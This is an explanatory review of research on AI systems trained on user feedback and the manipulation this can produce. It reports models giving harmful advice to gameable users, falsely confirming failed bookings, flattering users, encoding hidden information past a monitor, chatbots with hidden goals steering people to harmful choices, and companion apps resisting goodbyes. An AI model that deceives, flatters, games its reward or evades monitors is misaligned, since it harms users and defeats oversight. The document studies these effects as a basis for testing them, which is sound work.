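The model could have absorbed from human writing the idea that gullible people get bad advice. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers ran a version in which the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to give harmful replies to the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible profiles. It is hard to imagine ordinary text teaching a model to do this. Apart from favourite colour, the groups differed only in whether they rewarded encouragement,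 since the model, the training and the kinds of problem were the same for both. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the reward caused the behaviour.

In another version, half the users were gameable, but the two groups' opening messages did not differ, so the model had to work out each user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. The model gained nothing from harmful behavior toward the other users, since they gave high ratings to sound advice. An incentive to exploit some people can thus lead a system to harm others it mistakes for them.

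### Safeguards that left the incentive in place

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when this data made up three-quarters of the total, the model learned to give harmful replies in therapy conversations. The added data did improve its results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. Even apart from this effect, the tests were poor at detecting the problem, since the trained model scored about the same as the original when 2% of therapy users were gameable.

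Next, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In booking assistance, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these replies, even though it had access to the tool's error messages and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Users still gave bad ratings when they learned of the error, so the model still benefited from finding another way to avoid those ratings.

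In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model kept producing them. It had apparently learned from borderline examples and then produced more harmful conversations than those examples. A developer who inspected only the training data that passed the filter would have underestimated what the model had learned.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses similar therapy, advice and political settings with gameable users. It concludes that safety training can make harm more or less likely, depending on how the environment is designed.

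### Raters who could not check the answer

Paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues nevertheless argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that standard training makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. They tested this with human evaluators.

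In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe how they set out to build on the earlier paper and came to doubt it. In one of its tasks, a model reads a story, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, whatever the question. The code was cutting the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't see the story at all.

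A model in that position can't learn to be right, and its reward model can't reward it for being right, so it can only learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, let the model reason before answering and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. As the reward increased, accuracy fell from about 52% to 50% in the original set-up but rose from 49% to 72% in the corrected one.

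In both set-ups, a model can raise its score by sounding convincing, so a diagram of either contains the path from argument through the rater's belief to the rating. The set-ups differ in whether answering correctly is an easier way to earn a high rating than sounding convincing. The diagram can't show which is easier, and a developer can change this by giving raters what they need to check an answer.

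The correction doesn't show that annotator feedback is safe. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the original settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this incentive has affected products trained on user feedback. They object that the 2024 experiment provides little evidence about how strongly ordinary annotator training reveals it.

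### Training on real people's reactions

Companies can train several versions of a model and give them to large numbers of real users, which most academic researchers can't do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its chatbot. Users could attach a heart to a reply, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then used it to train versions of Llama 3 70B.

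Three versions differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had beside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
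| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version that gave zero weight to hearts is a control, which most studies of chat models lack. Its training was otherwise the same, so we can attribute the differences to the reward for hearts. The other two versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The extra hearts came mostly from role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The 28% rise meant about 1.28 hearts per thousand replies instead of 1.

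It is less clear that the chat model was manipulating anyone. Past replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, probably because people give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model could not distinguish between a farewell causing the heart and merely appearing beside it, so the chat model learned to say goodbye even when the user had just arrived. This is a flaw in the reward model's prediction, and it could have appeared even if farewells had no effect on users' moods.

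Han and colleagues measured hearts, not what users felt or believed. They note that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so the heart score gave the chat model little incentive to tell the truth. Any such incentive had to come from the other two scores. The experiment shows that rewarding hearts changed the model's manner and that users responded, but not whether users came away with more false beliefs.

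Kirk and colleagues, whose comparison of real and simulated users appears above, also offer a rough measure of how much flattery pays. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that people had given to other models' replies in 2023. In 2025, some of those people compared the tuned versions with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the tuned versions, rating them 4 to 6 points higher out of 100. A separate model, GPT-5.4, graded the replies for several traits:

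| Trait | Rise after tuning (10-point scale) | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete content | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The last column multiplies the two before it to estimate how much each trait added to the rating. Being specific, which helps the user, added the most, but flattery and friendliness together added almost as much. A developer who looked only at the higher ratings would not know how much of the improvement came from each trait.

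These figures are correlations. The middle column adjusts for the length of the replies and for the other traits, but people may have rated a flattering conversation highly for some other reason that nobody graded. The control is also weaker than Meta's because it is the original model, which had no training on these ratings. A closer comparison would be a second model tuned on the same replies with the ratings shuffled, so that flattery no longer went with a high score. The study shows that tuning on real people's ratings made the model more flattering, but it doesn't show that the reward for flattery caused the change.

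### Removing the reward for longer plans

In the settings above, the model could earn its rating within one or two replies. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models were not clearly more harmful. As such training improves, a chat model could gain by preparing a person in one reply and benefiting several replies later. *MONA*, a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests its remedy for incentives of this longer kind, the training method mentioned earlier that ignores later rewards. In each state *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

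$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still pursue distant goals because the overseer can approve of steps towards them.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. As with the assistant's leading question, the first action determines what will earn points in the second. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With the new method, it scored lower in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

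In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text. In the researchers' made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, then approved or rejected accordingly. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The swap did not affect the model trained with the new method, which was about as accurate as possible without knowing nationality.

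The comparison is a good test of cause because the models differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first. Both received the same rewards at each step and tried the trick during training, but only the model with this added reinforcement adopted it. Neither experiment involved a person's beliefs, however, so they support the theory of multi-step incentives more than any claim about manipulating people.

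The method reduces performance because an agent can't learn a plan that works for reasons its overseer doesn't understand, even if the plan is excellent. *MONA* gives the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. The paper recommends against using the method on the systems of early 2025, on the grounds that people could still notice and correct their misbehaviour.

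The method also can't prevent flattery within a single reply, because the agent still has a control incentive on the overseer's approval and can gain by making a poor action look promising. In the earlier settings, it could help with action advice, where the model benefits from ratings given after the user has acted. It wouldn't help with therapy talk, where the conversation ends after one reply, or with a false booking confirmation that users rate highly at once.

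One way to deal with flattery is to ask people to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out. A user who learns that the flight was never booked will presumably withdraw the thumbs up. *MONA* cites a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to do this with simulated outcomes, but objects that it would again reward agents for longer plans. In the loan experiment, when approval for the rewritten text depended on the decision that a separate, fixed model then made from it, the agent again learned to convey nationality without the monitor detecting it. Developers may therefore have to choose between ratings that an agent can get by telling a pleasant lie and ratings that it can get by arranging the outcome.

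### What the finished model has learned

Removing a reward doesn't guarantee that a model won't manipulate anyone. *MONA* acknowledges that other parts of a model's training may have given it a character that leads it to do things this reward never encouraged. A model can also apply what it learned in one setting to another. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained only on action advice consistently lied in booking assistance, where it had never received a rating. An analyst who drew a separate diagram for each product would miss this, because the diagram for booking assistance wouldn't show the incentive that led to the lying.

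The researchers also gave a trained therapy model a private scratchpad and asked it to explain its motives before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it recommended drugs to a man who was trying to stay off them, and its notes included the aim of validating his beliefs to keep him coming back. Those notes read like a plan to win approval, but Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent from the scratchpad. The model had not used one during training, the instructions pressed it hard to produce motives, and what a model writes about its reasoning may not determine its reply.

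Meta's chatbot provides weak evidence in the other direction. The version trained with the most weight on heart reactions sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This seems unlikely to earn a heart, and looks more like a habit that had been rewarded in other conversations.

To distinguish a habit from a goal, researchers could finish training, then change what earns a high rating and tell the model. For example, they could tell a model that had learned to flatter that a particular user gives high ratings only to blunt criticism. A model with a habit of flattery would probably keep flattering this user, whereas a model seeking high ratings would become blunt. The experiments with gameable users and with hearts varied the reward during training, so they show what behavior the reward produced but not whether the model learned a habit or a goal.

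## Studies of people and of deployed products

A system can gain by changing people only if its output changes them and that change affects its score. In the training experiments on language models, researchers could build both effects into their simulated users. With real people, each effect needs its own evidence. Human trials can test the first, because researchers can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. Evidence for the second usually has to come from the company that runs the product.

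### Chatbots with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4o. Each person considered three scenarios, either about purchases or about emotional difficulties such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that cost more than the budget allowed. Participants rated the four options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

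The neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user. The second had a secret points scheme that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. The third had the same scheme plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second chatbot and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the paper's abstract reports 62.3% with the second chatbot and 35.8% with the neutral one, but its results section reports 61.4% and 28.3%. The reported effect size (Cohen's *h* of 0.68, between the conventional thresholds for medium and large) fits the figures in the results section. In both sets of figures, the gap is more than 25 percentage points.

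In the purchase scenarios, 87% of participants found the second chatbot helpful and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers hadn't asked about motives directly. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary user and had no money at stake, so they may have deferred to the chatbot more readily than they would when choosing for themselves.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used questions that people might ask in their own lives, such as whether to start investing. The 1,035 participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether the model had a hidden goal, whether that goal was harmful or benign, and whether the model had a profile of the participant.

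When the chatbot had a harmful goal, people had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). Beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden goal, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation.

### Telling people about the goal

Accounts of manipulation draw on four features, and covertness is the easiest of them to vary in an experiment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot adapted from the harmful one in the previous trial. For 238 of them, an interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation and named the hidden goal each might serve.

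Beliefs moved toward the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a difference of 12 points, or half a standard deviation. The 15.3 points are a poor measure of the chatbot's effect because no group talked to a neutral chatbot. The software also steered people to topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. The 12-point difference avoids both problems because the two groups talked to the same chatbot and chose their topics in the same way.

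That difference suggests that much of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing what it was doing. Some participants may also have given a lower rating because the warnings implied that they should. People who knew about the tactics were still somewhat willing to follow the advice. The interface reduced their intention to act on it by about half a standard deviation, but their trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84.

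### Conversation compared with reading

Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of trials on its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Two groups talked to a model that had a covert goal. It was instructed not to deceive the first group and to use particular manipulative tactics on the second. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

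The table shows how many people switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, among those who began on the opposite side. Odds ratios relative to the cards are in brackets.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model with a covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Investment | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

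For investments, the model had a large advantage over the cards. People who had talked to either version were also more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy (about 60%, against 52% of those who had read the cards). For health, the model without tactics did no better than the cards and may have done worse. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it repetitive, and that the health cards, which imitated customer reviews, were unusually persuasive.

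These figures compare people who talked to a slanted chatbot with people who read slanted text. Without a group that talked to a neutral chatbot, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the chatbot's covert goal and how much from being able to ask questions. A person who changes funds after a chatbot explains how the funds work may have done so because they understood them better. The trial by Sabour and colleagues is much smaller but has a better control for separating these effects.

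Results in India also differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an effect size measured in one country is a poor guide to the effect in another.

### Ability and tendency

In all four trials, the experimenters gave the chatbot its goal. The points scheme in the 2025 trial was only text in the model's instructions, and earning points didn't change the model as a training reward would. The trials therefore show what a system can do to people once it has a goal, but not whether training on clicks or ratings would give it one.

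DeepMind's researchers also counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. With simulated users, the researchers could also test a version instructed only to help the user decide. In these conversations, cues appeared in 1.9% of that version's replies, against 22.3% for the model with a covert goal, so most of this behaviour depended on having a covert goal.

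A model with a goal needs little further help to influence people. In the 2025 trial, giving the model a list of psychological techniques hardly changed how often people switched to harmful options. In DeepMind's trial, telling the model to manipulate people made no significant difference to how many switched sides on policy and investment. So if training gave a model a reason to change people, its developers wouldn't have to teach it how.

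Counting manipulative phrases is also a poor way to measure influence. In DeepMind's data, people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged a group of people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting. Shen and colleagues ran four published methods for detecting manipulation on their transcripts. Only one of the resulting scores correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and that correlation was 0.14. GPT-4o did better at predicting each person's new rating from the transcript, with a correlation of 0.46, but its average error of 14 points was nearly as large as the average shift.

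Researchers took all these measurements soon after the conversation. That is enough to establish the first arrow for a system that is rewarded immediately, such as a chatbot that gets a thumbs up for its last reply. If the reward comes later, the change has to last until then, and the researchers didn't follow people long enough to find out whether it does.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media feeds give better evidence about what a real score rewards, because some platforms also offer a feed that isn't ranked by engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether the user would reply, share, linger and so on. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the algorithm's top ten posts and the ten most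 recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order.

| Outcome | Difference from the chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side in posts | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| How much readers wanted such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
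| How much readers wanted such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

The ranking selected angrier posts, and people felt angrier and thought worse of their opponents after reading them. The last row is evidence against the innocent explanation that such political posts rank highly because people want them. In Twitter's own randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed.

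The ranking increased both anger and time spent, but neither has to cause the other, so these findings don't show that Twitter gained by making people angry. People may spend longer on a heated argument because it is interesting, and be angrier afterwards. In the worked example on clicks, a randomised test would have favoured provocative posts whether or not the user's opinion affected the score. Twitter's tests similarly measured the ranking's whole effect on time spent, without separating the part caused by changes in the reader's state of mind.

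Russell's version of the worry also requires lasting changes, since it is about users becoming more predictable, but the audit covers only one moment. Milli and colleagues point to experiments by Andrew Guess and others, also from 2023, which measured the effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking over two weeks to three months. They found no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side. The experiments don't rule out slower effects on everybody at once. If a ranking promotes angry posts, people may learn to write angrier ones, which will also reach users of the chronological feed.

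The audit also tried ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This ranking wouldn't remove the control incentive either, because a person whose opinions change will also change their answers about what they want to read.

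### Companion apps and goodbyes

A company whose app earns more from longer conversations has a reason to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a GPT model write the user's side of a conversation. After the chatbot's fourth reply, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. They collected 200 answers from each of six apps, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some answers implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or suggested that the user couldn't leave without the chatbot's agreement.

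The timing of these replies is suspicious because a user who says goodbye is about to stop adding to time spent. But this part of the research involved no human users, so it shows what the apps do without testing either arrow. To test whether such replies keep people talking, researchers could give some users a reply that urges them to stay and others a plain goodbye, then count the messages that follow.

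Even a large difference would not show why people stayed. They might stay because they feel guilty, to answer a question out of politeness, or to complain. All three add to the time spent, but the first is much closer to manipulation because the app gains by changing the person's state of mind.

The replies may not come from training on engagement, since a model can learn such pleas by imitating human writing. Some apps also let users write a character's instructions, and a user may have wanted a needy one. In either case, the app's operator could profit from the clinging reply without the model having been rewarded for it.

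### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most direct evidence about a real training signal comes from OpenAI's account of its own mistake. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

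OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies.

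OpenAI relied on users' approval again when it decided whether to release the update. A small number of people tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-launch checks tested for flattery, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. This resembles the selection step in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, where keeping the best-scoring learners revealed an incentive that their ordinary training had hidden. A company that releases whichever version users prefer can end up selecting for flattery even if no reward in training favours it.

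The account is strong evidence in some ways, because it comes from the people who set the rewards, identifies a particular signal, and is unflattering to the company. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI also didn't report on a version trained without the thumbs signal, whereas Meta made a similar comparison by varying the weight on hearts.

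The account also includes no measure of what users came to believe, and a flattering reply can please someone briefly without changing their opinions. The episode therefore supports the claim that a deployed system had an incentive to please people and probably acted on it, but it leaves open whether the system also gained by changing their beliefs or making them dependent.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That weighting should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it would also reward the model for effects that build up over weeks, which could include growing reliance on ChatGPT. In the simulations of recommenders, a longer horizon gave the system more ways to increase its reward by changing its users.

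### Why outsiders rarely establish an incentive

An analyst needs to know how the score is calculated to draw the last arrow in the diagram. Companies seldom publish this, and a partial description may not be enough. OpenAI disclosed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but not how much weight it gave them, and the strength of any incentive to flatter depends on that weight. Investigators may also be unable to get the logs they need. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts who considered AI agents assembled from several companies' models, tools and stored data. The logs may belong to a company other than the one under investigation. Keeping fuller logs would help, but they would contain users' private conversations.

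A second difficulty is that people design, train and sell these systems, and their motives can produce the same behavior as the system's incentives. Suppose a companion app answers a goodbye with "Are you leaving already?" A designer may have written that line into the instructions to increase revenue, or the model may have learned it from a reward for longer conversations. The difference may hardly matter for protecting the user, but it matters for incentive analysis. Deleting the instruction would solve the problem in the first case, while in the second the model would probably find another way to keep people talking.

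Users also choose which products they use and what they watch. Milli and colleagues review research that found viewers often reached extreme political videos on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many people had earlier feared that YouTube's recommendations were leading viewers to these videos. Similarly, if heavy users of companion apps are lonelier than other people, the apps may have made them lonely or lonely people may have sought out the apps. The algorithm influences even the chronological feed in the Twitter audit, because people tend to follow accounts that it has already shown them.

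Transcripts don't remove these problems. Smith and colleagues tried to label manipulative tactics from the text of conversations alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The trial's interface worked only because the chatbot recorded which tactic it had chosen before writing each reply, and an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot would not have that record.

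Researchers can't justify causing real harm to participants, so trials can't directly measure the significant harm that is a condition of the EU's ban. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used invented funds and supplements for this reason.

### What would settle the question

Someone with access to a product could test the two arrows separately. To test the first, the company would train two versions of its system that differ only in whether the suspect signal, such as a thumbs-up, counts toward the reward. It would assign users to the versions at random, and an independent team would survey them weeks later about their beliefs and habits. The survey would have to include people who had stopped using the product. Otherwise, a version that drove moderate users away could look like one that had made its users more extreme.

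If beliefs differed between the groups, the reward for thumbs up would have caused the system to change people's beliefs, but the change could still be a side effect. To find out whether the change raises the system's reward, researchers would have to change people's beliefs by some other means and measure the effect on the reward. Suppose a chatbot tends to leave users overconfident about risky investments. Researchers could give a random half of those users a short course on investment risk that doesn't mention the chatbot, then have both halves rate the same replies. If the half that took the course gave fewer thumbs up, overconfidence was earning the system part of its reward, whereas equal ratings would mean it was earning the system nothing.

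The disclosure interface that Smith and colleagues tested changed what people came to believe while the chatbot kept the same goal, as this second test requires. But it also lowered their trust in the chatbot, from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and that would probably lower ratings even if users' beliefs about investing had no effect on the ratings. The course avoids this problem as long as users don't connect it with the chatbot.

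Neither test needs much new infrastructure. Twitter compared its two feeds on randomly chosen users, Meta compared three weights for heart reactions, and OpenAI tries its updates on small groups before release. These companies recorded what users clicked on, how long they stayed or what they rated highly. They would also have to ask users what they believe, and let someone outside the company see both the answers and the definition of the score.
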